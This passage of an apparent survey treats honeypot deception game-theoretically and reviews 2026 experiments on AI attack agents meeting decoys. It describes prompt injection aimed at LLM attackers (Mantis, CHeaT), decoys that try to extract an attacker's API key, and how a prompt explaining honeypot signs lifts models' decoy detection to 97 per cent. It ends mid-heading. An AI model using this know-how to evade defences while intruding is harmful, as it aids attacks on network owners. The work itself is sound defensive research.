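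*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) sets out the usual argument for the assumption, which is that the defender acts repeatedly and has a reputation to protect, and the attacker can watch for a while before it moves. In the running example, cheating gains the defender 2.86 per machine once. If attackers then stop believing the labels, the defender loses 3.34 per machine in every later encounter. Keeping to the policy is worthwhile if, after each encounter, there is more than about a 46 per cent chance of another with an attacker who would have heard about the cheating. A chance that high is plausible for airport checkpoints, which the same people can watch for weeks. It is less plausible for network intrusions, where each intruder may come only once and rival groups have little reason to share what they learn.

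Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that attackers always study the defender's policy, since doing so can be expensive. They found that in games where guards protect targets, the defender need not know whether the attacker has been watching, provided that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it. The strategy the defender would commit to is then also a Nash equilibrium strategy. This equivalence can fail when the attacker can strike several targets at once, as a network intruder can. It also fails for labels, because a defender whose policy nobody observed would prefer to relabel the 26 machines it had labelled truthfully.

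In the running example, the defender risks little if the attacker does not know the policy and assumes that the labels mean nothing. The attacker then attacks everything, and the defender gets −5.5, the same as without commitment. Misjudging the attacker's payoffs is a more serious risk, because the best policy leaves the attacker almost indifferent between attacking the machines labelled "honeypot" and leaving them alone. If the attacker gains 16 from a real machine instead of 15, attacking those 74 machines becomes worthwhile and all the protection disappears. Mislabelling only 35 real machines would still deter an attacker that gained up to about 18.8, but it would lower the defender's payoff from −2.16 to −3.15.

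## Attackers who do not suspect deception

The attackers in the models so far know that some machines are honeypots and roughly how many, so they discount what the defender shows them. Attackers who allow for decoys in this way are deception-aware, while unaware attackers never consider that a machine might be a decoy. A script that looks for one software flaw is always unaware, but a person may be unaware on one network and suspect decoys on the next.

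An unaware attacker gives honeypots a prior probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. Even with a detector that catches 98 per cent of honeypots, it would attribute every alarm to something else, such as a slow connection. An attacker that expects one machine in a hundred to be a honeypot, by contrast, will conclude that it has probably found one after enough warning signs.

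### An attacker that attacks everything

In the running example, an unaware attacker expects 15 from every machine and attacks them all. The defender loses 10 on each real machine and gains 5 from each honeypot. An aware attacker without a detector does the same while honeypots are scarce, but withdraws once there are enough of them. With seven real machines, the defender's totals are:

| Honeypots | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
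|---|---|---|
| 3 | −55 | −55 |
| 5 | −45 | +7 |
| 10 | −20 | +7 |
| 16 | +10 | +7 |
| 20 | +30 | +7 |

Against an unaware attacker, each honeypot improves the total by 5. A defender with five to fifteen honeypots does better if intruders know about them, while one with sixteen or more does better if they don't.

The middle column assumes that the attacker continues after hitting a honeypot. If it instead attacks the machines in random order and the first honeypot ends the intrusion, it reaches 7/(H + 1) real machines on average, where H is the number of honeypots. With five honeypots, that is about 1.2 machines, and the defender's total is −0.8 instead of −45. Deterring the attacker would still be better, with a total of +7.

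### Two players in two different games

A hypergame describes a conflict that the players understand differently. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines it as a collection of games, one for each player, each containing the players, actions and preferences that player believes exist.

Take a defender with seven real machines that can plant five honeypots beside them, at a total upkeep of 2. At the same time, the attacker decides whether to attack every machine it finds or stay away. The defender's payoff comes first:

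| | Attacker attacks | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| No honeypots | −70, +105 | +7, 0 |
| Five honeypots | −47, −5 | +5, 0 |

If both players know the whole table, the only equilibrium is mixed. The defender plants honeypots about 95 per cent of the time, the attacker attacks 8 per cent of the time, and the defender gets +0.8 on average.

If the attacker does not know that honeypots exist, its version of the table has only the top row, so it attacks. If the defender knows this, it plants the honeypots, because −47 is better than −70. The attacker expected +105 and gets −5, an outcome hypergame theorists call strategic surprise. The defender gains 23 from the surprise but would have done far better against an attacker that knew the whole table.

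Theorists classify hypergames by how much each player knows about the differences between the players' views of the game. In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the others see a different game. The defender above does realise this, so the game is second-level. If the attacker had spotted the honeypots and pretended otherwise, the game would be third-level, because the attacker would be acting on what the defender believes about the attacker's view. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at the third level because people seldom reason any further.

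A hypergame Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's version of the game. In such an equilibrium, each player sees the other make a move it considers reasonable, so the moves do not reveal anyone's mistake, although the payoffs might. The honeypot example has no such equilibrium. In the attacker's version, the only equilibrium is that the defender plants no honeypots and the attacker attacks, but a defender that knows the whole table would plant them. A simpler method, solving the attacker's game and then finding the defender's best reply, predicts that the defender plants honeypots and the attacker attacks. This prediction holds only until the attacker recognises a honeypot.

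The equilibrium concept takes each player's view as given, so it doesn't explain why an attacker overlooks honeypots or how long the mistake lasts. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, trace such weaknesses either to a lack of knowledge, expertise or access to information, or to biases such as seeking confirmation of existing beliefs or neglecting how common something is. The source affects how long a deception works, because reading about honeypots can correct an attacker's ignorance but may not correct a bias.

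Some models let the players' views change during the game. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fleet of surveillance drones protected by decoy drones that emit strong radio signals. The attacker guesses from the signals which drones to strike, the defender only partly observes how the attacker chooses, and either can be wrong. The defender's learning program uses its current view of the attacker to narrow its choices. In the simulations, the program achieved up to twice the mission performance of defences without decoy drones.

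### Preparing for the wrong attacker

A defender rarely knows whether the next attacker will suspect deception. Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries*, studied how much the defender loses by guessing wrong. In their Cyber Deception Game, which is zero-sum, the defender decides how each machine answers a network scan, and the attacker then chooses a machine by its appearance.

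Their example has three machines, worth 10, 0 and 6 to the attacker. The machine worth 10 can only look like a Linux computer, and the one worth 6 can only look like a Windows computer. The worthless machine can look like either. An attacker that cannot tell two machines apart picks one of them at random, so its average gain depends on where the defender puts the worthless machine:

| Worthless machine looks like | Gain from attacking "Linux" | Gain from attacking "Windows" |
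|---|---|---|
| Linux | 5 | 6 |
| Windows | 10 | 3 |

The paper's "powerful" attacker knows the defender's scheme and picks the better target, so it gains 6 in the first row and 10 in the second. Against this attacker, the defender should make the worthless machine look like Linux. The "naive" attacker has fixed preferences, which the defender knows, perhaps because the attacker relies on a public database of vulnerabilities. If the naive attacker always attacks Windows, the defender can cut its gain from 6 to 3 by making the worthless machine look like Windows. But if the attacker turns out to be powerful, it gains 10. The Windows disguise therefore lowers the attacker's expected gain only if the defender is more than 57 per cent sure that the attacker is naive.

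Schlenker and colleagues found the same trade-off in randomly generated networks. Disguises designed for naive attackers did much worse against aware ones in all but the smallest networks, while disguises designed for aware attackers lost much of the possible advantage over naive ones. No disguise can reduce an aware attacker's gain below the average value of the machines, which is 5.3 in the example. The researchers note that real attackers fall between the two extremes.

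### When caution changes nothing

*A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) proves that, in its model, an attacker that expects deception chooses from the same set of strategies as one that does not. The deceiver shows the attacker a false table of payoffs, and a budget limits how far it can alter the payoffs of each of the attacker's options. A "trusting" attacker takes the false table at face value. A "robust" attacker knows the budget and chooses the strategy that does best under the worst lie the budget allows.

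Suppose three machines appear to be worth 10, 8 and 6 to an attacker, and the defender may have overstated each value by up to 3. The trusting attacker chooses the first machine, and so does the robust attacker, who assumes values of 7, 5 and 3. The proof extends this to games in which both players randomise. In the worst case, the defender plays a single action and uses its whole deception budget on that action's payoffs. This lowers the attacker's payoff by the same amount for every option, so the attacker's best choice stays the same.

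The result depends on the defender being able to overstate every option by the same amount. If it could overstate the first machine's value by up to 5 but the second's by only 1, the worst cases would be 5 and 7, and a cautious attacker would switch to the second. In the running example, a honeypot can make a loss of 22 look like a gain of 15, but the defender cannot misrepresent the 0 that an attacker gets by withdrawing. An attacker that guarded against the worst case would therefore withdraw as soon as it knew of a single honeypot that it couldn't identify. The theorem applies to an intruder that is determined to attack something and doesn't know which claims are the most inflated.

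Gould and Vamvoudakis also show that a deceiver gains nothing from lying if it insists on a strategy that is safe against every possible response, because the victim might choose well despite the lie. To benefit from lying, the deceiver has to predict the victim's choice, and real attackers' choices cannot be predicted from theory alone.

### Professional attackers and decoys

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes the design of the largest controlled experiment on this question. The participants were red-teamers, professionals who test networks by attacking them with permission. Each attacked an identical copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. For half of the groups, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but could not be broken into. Half of the groups, one with decoys and one without, read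 a warning that there might be deception on the network.

*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the first day's results for 123 participants. The table includes EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows that worked on several of the real machines.

| Group | Participants | Successful break-ins reported (average) | EternalBlue attempts detected on real machines (average) | Participants who stole valuable files |
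|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

Decoys clearly hampered the attackers, and every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before breaking into a real machine. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, although the averages in the second row point towards one. False warnings may have had little effect because the simulated network contained few oddities that a suspicious intruder could mistake for a trap. Some participants still thought they had found traps, and one who had been warned reported that a network without decoys was "filled with deception".

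The evidence that a warning slows attackers down is mixed. Warned participants took 175 minutes on average to aim their main attack tool at a real machine, compared with 129 for the others, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Where there were decoys, warned participants first touched one after 12 minutes, compared with 21 for the others, and aimed the tool at twice as many. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that many went looking for the deception, and one participant admitted wasting a lot of time on this. The paper makes many comparisons and omits most of the non-significant ones, so a single significant result deserves less weight than the overall pattern.

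Attackers can remain unaware of deception for a long time. Participants who faced decoys without a warning got 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, nearly three times as many as any other group. They tended to repeat a failed attack and blame their tools or themselves. Only one person in the study correctly identified any decoy. That person had read the warning and also mistook several real machines for decoys.

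Participants also said at the end of the day whether they believed deception was present. Two raters scored the answers from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the average was 3.6 with decoys and 2.2 without. The warning raised the average only from 2.6 to 3.2, which was not significant. Experience of the network therefore raised suspicion more than the warning did, but suspicion rarely helped participants identify the decoys.

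The study provides little evidence about deterrence. Half of the machines were decoys, a share at which an aware attacker in the running example would withdraw. But participants lost only time by attacking a decoy, and they had agreed to attack for the whole day. That puts the deterrence threshold close to zero, so the theory also predicts that they would keep attacking.

### People who called the bluff

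In the Insider Attack Game, players did have something to lose and could withdraw. *Adaptive Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 100 people each played 100 rounds as a dishonest employee. Each round, the player chose one of six computers, two of which security analysts were monitoring. Every monitored computer and half of the others then showed a warning that the computer was being monitored. Half of the warnings were therefore bluffs, and the designers had set this rate so that attacking after a warning was worth zero on average, the same as withdrawing.

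The theory predicts that a rational player withdraws after every warning and so attacks in a third of the rounds. People attacked in almost 80 per cent of all rounds and in more than 70 per cent of those with a warning.

Cranford and colleagues explain this with a model of memory. The simulated player estimates the value of an attack from similar past attempts, giving more weight to recent and frequent ones. It also stores the outcome it expected as though it had happened, so an optimistic player stays optimistic. The model matched people's behaviour closely. In the model, a player who attacks despite a warning and wins comes to distrust the next warning.

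But ignoring the warnings was not necessarily a mistake, because an attack after a warning was worth zero on average. The prediction depends on the assumption that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. In the running example, a defender that commits to its labels relies on the same assumption for the 74 machines in 100 that it labels "honeypot". If attackers struck those machines 70 per cent of the time, the defender would get about −4.5 per machine, which is much worse than the predicted −2.16 and only slightly better than the −5.5 it gets without commitment.

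Cranford and colleagues tried to restore belief in the warnings by adapting them to each player. When a player attacked too often, the program stopped bluffing for a while, so anyone who ignored a warning lost points. Players heeded the warnings more often than under the fixed scheme, but still attacked more than the memory model had predicted.

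## How AI attackers behave when they meet decoys

The human participants in the earlier experiments rarely recognised decoys, and warnings changed their behaviour less than theory predicted. Researchers have since put AI attackers in similar situations, mostly in 2026. They can run a program hundreds of times against the same network, changing only one part of its instructions. They can estimate β and α by counting how often the attacker flags decoys and how often it flags real machines by mistake.

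### The earliest defences against AI attackers

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a system that automatically sets up decoys and feeds misleading text to the language model behind an attack. It relies on prompt injection, which means placing instructions for a language model in text that the model should treat as data. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presented CHeaT, a collection of defences that exploit language models' biases and limited memory to hide assets, expose attackers or trap them in loops. According to *Rouxii*, CHeaT protected all eleven machines in its tests, and most of its techniques need no prompt injection.

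The attackers in both projects had no special means of recognising decoys, so they come closest to the unaware attacker in the game-theoretic models. Simulations by Schlenker and colleagues showed that success against such attackers is a poor guide to success against aware ones. Prompt injection may also become less effective over time. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Mantis paper, notes that developers increasingly train AI models to resist it.

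### Evidence and its interpretation

*Rouxii* (September 2026) tests what happens when the attacker knows what honeypots look like. Its attacker is a program in which a language model chooses from a fixed set of probes, reads the results and labels each service on a network as a honeypot, real or absent. The experiment used three openly available models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with 27 to 32 billion parameters). Each model attacked each of eleven small networks twelve times. The networks combined a remote-login (SSH) server, either genuine or imitated, with imitations of industrial equipment.

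Two groups of runs used the same models, probes and networks and differed only in the prompt. One group's prompt explained the known signs of honeypots and gave a rule for classifying machines. These runs and those of two other attack programs, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, produced 1,544 attack reports in total.

The models identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots (19 per cent) without the explanation and 979 (97 per cent) with it. False alarms on the real SSH server fell from 7 in 142 to 1 in 142. If the explanation had only made the models more suspicious, false alarms would have risen too.

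The logs contain at least one known sign of a honeypot in almost every case in both groups (1,232 of 1,237 without the explanation and 1,247 of 1,252 with it). The models without the explanation saw these signs but usually did not connect them with honeypots. In the terms used earlier, they had the observation x but not the frequencies D(x) and R(x), so they could not tell that x was more common on decoys.

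Recognition rates differed greatly between services, with an average of 19 per cent. Gemma recognised all 48 imitation SSH servers without help and never flagged the real one. On three industrial protocols, the three models together recognised only 9 of 648 honeypots without the explanation and 623 with it. *Rouxii* attributes the gap to training data, which contain much more about SSH and web servers than about industrial controllers.

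Only the SSH results allow an estimate of both β and α, because the SSH server was the only service with a genuine counterpart. The last column applies the running example's payoffs to each attacker. If the defender shows every machine as real, it needs slightly more than (15/22) × (1 − α)/(1 − β) honeypots per real machine to deter an attacker that avoids whatever it flags.

| Attacker | Imitation SSH servers flagged | Real SSH servers flagged | Honeypots needed beside seven real machines |
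|---|---|---|---|
| Rouxii without the explanation | 98 of 144 (β ≈ 0.68) | 7 of 144 (α ≈ 0.05) | 15 |
| Rouxii with the explanation | 141 of 144 (β ≈ 0.98) | 1 of 144 (α ≈ 0.01) | 228 |
| PentestGPT | 8 of 144 (β ≈ 0.06) | 19 of 144 (α ≈ 0.13) | 5 |
| HackingBuddy | 31 of 198 (β ≈ 0.16) | 35 of 198 (α ≈ 0.18) | 5 |

PentestGPT and HackingBuddy flagged the real server at least as often as the imitation, so their alarms do not meet the definition of a detector. Deterring an attacker that ignored such alarms would take as many honeypots as deterring one with no detector. PentestGPT's counts are low partly because it often got stuck. Across all services, it never reached a verdict on 511 of 1,008 honeypots, and it made claims about another 115 without contacting them.

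The program prompted for a label and offered "honeypot" as one of the choices, so even the uninformed models had a reason to consider decoys and were not strictly unaware of them. *Rouxii* therefore compares an attacker that has a mediocre detector with one that has an excellent detector. A change of prompt, which takes an attacker almost no effort, raised β − α from 0.63 to 0.97 on SSH.

The 97 per cent applies to honeypots whose weaknesses researchers had already published. The prompt told the models which signs to look for on three popular open-source programs, so the result shows how reliably they apply a known rule. An unfamiliar honeypot might still fool them. The experiment included no genuine industrial devices, so the high β on industrial services has no matching α, and a model that called every industrial device a honeypot would have scored 100 per cent.

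Attackers did not always withdraw when they recognised a honeypot. When the program offered the models the chance to sabotage honeypots they had recognised, the informed group accepted in 655 of 663 cases and the uninformed group in 140 of 195. The signaling game does not include this option. If disabling a honeypot or corrupting its records cut the attacker's loss from 22 to 5, the defender would need slightly more than three honeypots per real machine to deter an attack, instead of 0.68.

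### Imperfect detectors and a limited budget

The attacker in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (September 2026) most closely resembles the one in Pawlick and Zhu's game. It knows that some machines are honeypots, tests for them with a method that can fail, and uses the result to decide where to attack. It combines an existing attack program with OpenAI's o3-mini model, and its possible targets were 12 deliberately vulnerable real machines and 8 honeypots.

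Before entering a machine, the attacker ran a conventional program that compared the machine's replies with those of known honeypots. The program flagged 4 of the 8 honeypots and none of the 12 real machines, so the estimates are β = 0.5 and α = 0. With so few machines, the true β could be between about 0.16 and 0.84, and α could be as high as 0.26.

The pool is 40 per cent honeypots, almost exactly the deterrence threshold in the running example. With that example's payoffs, this detector would raise an attacker's average gain from 0.2 to 4.6 per machine, and the defender would need 17 honeypots instead of 9 to deter attacks on the 12 real machines.

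A second test, which the attacker ran after breaking in, correctly identified all 8 honeypots and all 8 real machines it was tried on. It worked because the researchers had blocked the honeypots from connecting to an outside computer but had allowed the real machines to do so. The test would mistake real servers for honeypots if a company restricted their outgoing connections, and it could miss a honeypot that allowed some connections.

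The experiment then limited how much the attacker could spend on the language model. Across three runs with the largest budget, the full strategy broke into 11 real machines. An attacker that divided its budget equally among the machines broke into 9, and one that chose at random broke into 7. The most this attacker could have achieved was 12. Without the test before entry, the full strategy's total fell to 10, and without the test after entry, it fell to 8. With the smallest budget, each of the three strategies broke into one machine in three runs, because the budget was too small for the choice of target to matter.

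These differences are suggestive at best, because each condition had only three runs. The attacker also lost only model fees when it entered a honeypot. In the running example, most of the attacker's loss of 22 reflects what the defender learns, but here the defenders were passive. The results therefore show how a detector helps an attacker avoid wasted effort, which is a weaker reason to avoid honeypots than fear of exposure.

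### Attacking a trap after recognising it

A detector helps an attacker only if the attacker acts on its alarms. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by its researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton in which models often failed to do so. The researchers gave 21 models a questionnaire of 174 items, such as file listings and web traffic, that contained neutral elements, real weaknesses and planted traps. The models made 10,962 decisions about what to attack. The researchers compared these with the answers of 47 people from an earlier study.

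The models attacked the traps 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the people. When a model identified something as a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked 73 per cent of the time. How often a model recognised traps was almost unrelated to how often it fell for them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a possible trap in 98 per cent of its reasoning and attacked 73 per cent of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick did so in 10 per cent and attacked 68 per cent.

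The models also found more of the real weaknesses than the people did, 77.6 per cent against 44 per cent. If the models' rates for traps and real weaknesses are comparable, they attacked both about equally often, so their choices did not distinguish between the two. If leaving a target alone counts as an alarm, the models' detection rate (β) and false-alarm rate (α) are both about 0.22. The same calculation for the people gives β ≈ 0.63 and α ≈ 0.56, which is also a weak detector.

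Attacking a suspected honeypot need not be a mistake. Choosing a trap as a target in a questionnaire has no consequences, so the loss on a honeypot is zero, and so is the deterrence threshold. The best strategy is then to attack anything that might be real. A model that writes "possibly a honeypot, but worth probing" is therefore giving the optimal answer under the theory. The study cannot show whether the same model would hold back if a wrong choice ended the attack.

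*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) tested models on working systems. The researchers took 11 web-hacking puzzles, each with a hidden answer, and added misleading items such as fake answers and false leads without changing the real solution. They did not tell the models about the traps, so this is a test of unaware attackers. In the clean versions, six models found 41 per cent of the answers. The researchers then compared the clean and trapped versions only for puzzles that a model had already solved without traps, so that a failure could not simply mean the puzzle was too hard for it.

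Models that still solved a trapped puzzle needed about 20 more steps. Depending on the model and the puzzle, the traps prevented anywhere from none to all of the earlier successes. Traps that tried to replace the model's goal or offered it attractive places to explore were the most effective. Because every attacker was unaware of the traps, the experiment does not show how much a warning would have helped, though Golinelli and colleagues expect that a warning would change the results.

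### Decoys beside a real weakness

A decoy can also be placed beside a real target that remains open to attack. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) tested this arrangement on a web application with one vulnerable address and one decoy address. The decoy's replies depended on what the attacker did. Eight publicly available attack programs each attacked the application three times with each of two language models under each condition, for 48 runs per condition.

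| Defence | Runs in which the attacker reached the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 (95.8%) |
| Decoy with fixed replies | 44 of 48 (91.7%) |
| Decoy with changing replies on a fixed schedule | 43 of 48 (89.6%) |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 (79.2%) |

A drop from 46 to 38 would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the runs were independent. They are not, because each combination of program and model ran three times, and the drop is concentrated in a few combinations. Two programs running on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash model account for five of the eight lost successes. Without those two combinations, successes fall only from 41 of 42 to 38 of 42.

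The decoy also tried to get each attacker to reveal the key it uses to access its language model. It succeeded in 9 of 48 runs, all among the 12 runs of the programs CAI and PentestAgent, which used DeepSeek models. The attacker never revealed its key in the 18 runs with Claude models, and Wang and colleagues found that these models had recognised the request as an attempt to steal it. For this one trap, β was therefore close to 1 for the Claude models and about 0.25 or less for the DeepSeek models in those two programs. Another program, Strix, could not reveal its key because its tools had no access to it.

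Recognising the trap made little difference to whether the attackers reached the real target. The Claude models reached it in 16 of 18 runs under AgentTrap and in 17 of 18 without a defence. An attacker that tried the decoy's address could still try the real one. This resembles the model of an unaware attacker, which attacks everything and continues after hitting a honeypot. In that model, each honeypot gives the defender some information but protects no real machine.

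Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, separated the effect of a decoy from that of ordinary security measures. The target was a small service that held protected records and had a flaw that leaked a working access key. In a preliminary test, a model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored all the decoys around the flaw, took the leaked key and exported the records in six requests. The test was only one run with each of two kinds of decoy, but it illustrates why an attacker that has found a real way in may never look at a decoy.

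The main experiment used a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, and three versions of the service.

| Version of the service | Attacker exported the records | Service blocked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi concludes that closing the leak prevented the exports and that the decoy's contribution was detection. But the experiment could not have shown the decoy preventing exports, because closing the leak had already reduced them to zero. Keeping the leak and adding a convincing fake key beside it would have tested whether decoys protect a real weakness. Companies often use decoys this way when they do not know where their weaknesses are.

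The experiment does allow an estimate of the attacker's detector if declining to use a key counts as an alarm. The model declined none of the 20 real keys and at most one of the 20 fake ones, so its false-alarm rate α is 0 and its detection rate β is at most 0.05. In the one run where it did not use the fake key, it tried another invalid key and showed no sign of suspecting a trap. The model therefore behaved almost exactly like the unaware attacker in the theory. The service blocked the attacker for 15 minutes after it used the fake key, but the attacker did not know this rule and so could not respond to it.

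Ghifiardi also tested the assumption that any contact with a decoy is suspicious. In one run with several AI agents, an agent with a legitimate task and its own valid key picked up the fake key, chose it over its own and lost its access. Only three such agents took part in the runs that used language models, so the rate at which legitimate agents take the bait is very uncertain. Even a much lower rate would matter when attackers are rare. If one client in a hundred is an attacker, and 95 per cent of attackers but only 10 per cent of legitimate AI agents take the bait, only about 9 per cent of alarms would come from attackers.

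### Moving the attacker to a copy

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (November 2026) tests a defense in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads the application's source code before the attack and plans fake pages, fake credentials and a list of places an attacker is likely to try. When a client touches a decoy or attacks one of the listed places, a router sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake secrets, so the defense does not rely on the attacker preferring the decoy. The paper also tests an augmented version that adds new decoys during the attack and has stricter rules for identifying attackers.

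The researchers tested two attackers on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 web applications with known critical flaws, and on 20 similar tasks they built. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked only CVE-Bench. ARTEX, an attack program running on the DeepSeek-V4-Flash model, attacked both sets. Criminals and spies used ARTEX in real intrusions within weeks of its release. The researchers did not tell either attacker whether a honeypot was present, but they asked both to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and asked Opus 4.8 to note any decoys it saw.

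| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, planned decoys | Real target compromised, augmented | Copy compromised, planned decoys | Copy compromised, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 | not recorded | not recorded |
| ARTEX, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 21 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 14 |

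The results for Opus 4.8 favour the defender, because the researchers designed the decoys after observing the same model on the same tasks. ARTEX on the new tasks is a fairer test. However, only 31 of the 40 ARTEX runs against planned decoys on CVE-Bench were valid. With no compromises in 31 runs, the true compromise rate could still be as high as 11 per cent.

ARTEX's attacks still worked, but they hit the copy. The signaling game doesn't cover this case, because chance fixes a machine's type before the attacker moves, and the type never changes. Here the address led to a real machine until the attacker gave itself away, and then to a decoy. An attacker that had carefully verified the machine at the start would have drawn a correct conclusion that later became false. It would have to keep checking, and each check could reveal it.

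The defender's safety then depends on how quickly the router identifies the attacker. On CVE-Bench, this took a median of 6 requests and 27 seconds. In two of the 31 valid runs, several attack attempts reached the real application before the router identified the attacker, though none succeeded. The router is also a detector, and its false-positive rate matters as much as that of the attacker's detector. A program that imitated an ordinary visitor by following links never triggered the switch in 117 runs, but it did not log in, search or upload files as real users do.

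In 110 valid runs with decoys, ARTEX's final reports listed a planted secret as a finding 37 times. ARTEX questioned 7 of these and reported the other 30 as genuine, which puts β at about 0.19. In five of those 30 runs, the report correctly called another item a decoy. No comparable count exists for genuine secrets, so α is unknown. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys, but the two attackers had different instructions and ways of reporting, so the difference may not be due to the models alone.

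The paper did not test a router that blocked the attacker after the same signs, so it cannot show that diverting the attacker to the copy works better than blocking it. Diversion may have an advantage because a blocked attacker knows it has been noticed and can return with a new identity, while a diverted one may carry on and report false results to its operator. The test also gave the attacker its own entrance to the application, so the router never had to work out which requests came from the same client. A router in real use would have to recognise clients by session or address, and it would treat an attacker that changed its identity as a new client.

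*AgentSnare* (2026) leaves the real target reachable and builds a decoy machine during the attack. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, no attack on the real target succeeded within three attempts on any of 15 CVE-Bench tasks. AgentTrap also left the target reachable, but 38 of 48 attacks got through. The tasks and attackers differ too much to say which feature explains the gap between these results. AgentTrap's attackers had a single flaw to find and nearly always found it when there was no defence, whereas attackers in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* failed on a third to a half of the CVE-Bench tasks even with no defence in place.

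### Real targets that pass for decoys

In the running example, the defender gains more by persuading an attacker that a real machine is a decoy (11) than by luring the attacker into a honeypot (5). Rowe and colleagues used the same idea in their "fake honeypots", but their evidence from human attackers was limited.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) is a more direct test, though Tracebit sells decoys. The company ran seven models in 773 simulated intrusions into a cloud account, with two hours per run to reach one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. One of the nine deception techniques was a fake security report that described the real targets as decoys. With this report alone, four of the models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek) together reached an objective in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40.

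If avoiding every real target counts as a false alarm, the report raised the false-alarm rate α from about 0.03 to 0.95 for the four models. Cheap-talk theory predicts no such effect on an aware attacker, meaning one that reasons about the defender. A defender can write a false report with almost no effort, so an aware attacker should ignore the report and rely on evidence from the machines themselves. The models instead behaved like unaware attackers, treating the report as a fact from a trustworthy source.

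The effect varied widely between models. With all nine techniques in use at once, four of the models reached no objective in 40 runs, but OpenAI's Astra reached one in 8 of 10 runs, Claude Opus in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10. Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects its own research to end up in models' training data. The test did not include an attacker that knew about false reports, and its comparisons exclude runs in which a model refused the task or its provider blocked it.

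### Identifying the attacker

A defender that knew which kind of attacker it faced could choose its deception to suit, instead of having to guess, as in Schlenker and colleagues' example. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that draw out differences in how AI attackers write and behave, so that the defender can infer which model is attacking. Their method identified the model from among 15 with about 90 per cent accuracy. In a separate test, it was 92 per cent accurate at identifying which of four control programs was running the model.

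Attackers told to give a false name still wrote in ways that helped identify them. An earlier system identified the correct model family in 98 per cent of sessions, but it only had to distinguish seven models in one scenario.

A defender who knows only which model is attacking cannot predict whether it will recognise decoys. In *Rouxii*, Qwen identified 16 per cent of honeypots with one prompt and 100 per cent with another. A defender that recognised Qwen and assumed the lower figure would be badly wrong if the operator had added a page of instructions. Knowing the model is more useful for predicting weaknesses that instructions do not easily remove, but the experiments have not established which weaknesses those are.

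In nearly all of these experiments, at least one side stays fixed. The honeypots in *Rouxii* did not change after the attacker learned to recognise them. AgentTrap changed its replies during an attack, but its attackers did not learn from one run to the next. The closest case to a learning attacker arose by accident in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*. All the ARTEX runs shared one database, and in 22 of 176 recorded runs the program retrieved notes from an earlier attack on the same flaw. The conclusion that the defence protected the real targets held without the affected tasks, but the researchers could not tell whether the notes had helped or misled the attacker.

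## Whether the equilibria are stable when both sides learn

At an equilibrium, both sides have finished adjusting, so a defender who plans around one needs to know whether real opponents would reach it and stay there. Stability can mean that neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, that small errors about the payoffs or the detector do little harm, that players who learn from experience reach the equilibrium, or that the equilibrium persists as detectors improve. The answer for the honeypot game differs with each sense.

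### Changing strategy alone

By definition, no player can gain by leaving an equilibrium if the others stay, but the loss from leaving varies widely. An attacker that cannot tell seven real machines from 14 honeypots loses 203 in total by attacking everything, but only 5 if there are five honeypots.

In the mixed equilibrium, each side's probabilities keep the other indifferent, so a player that drifts from its own probabilities loses nothing until its opponent notices and responds. Whether the equilibrium is stable therefore depends on how the players learn.

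### Small errors in the numbers

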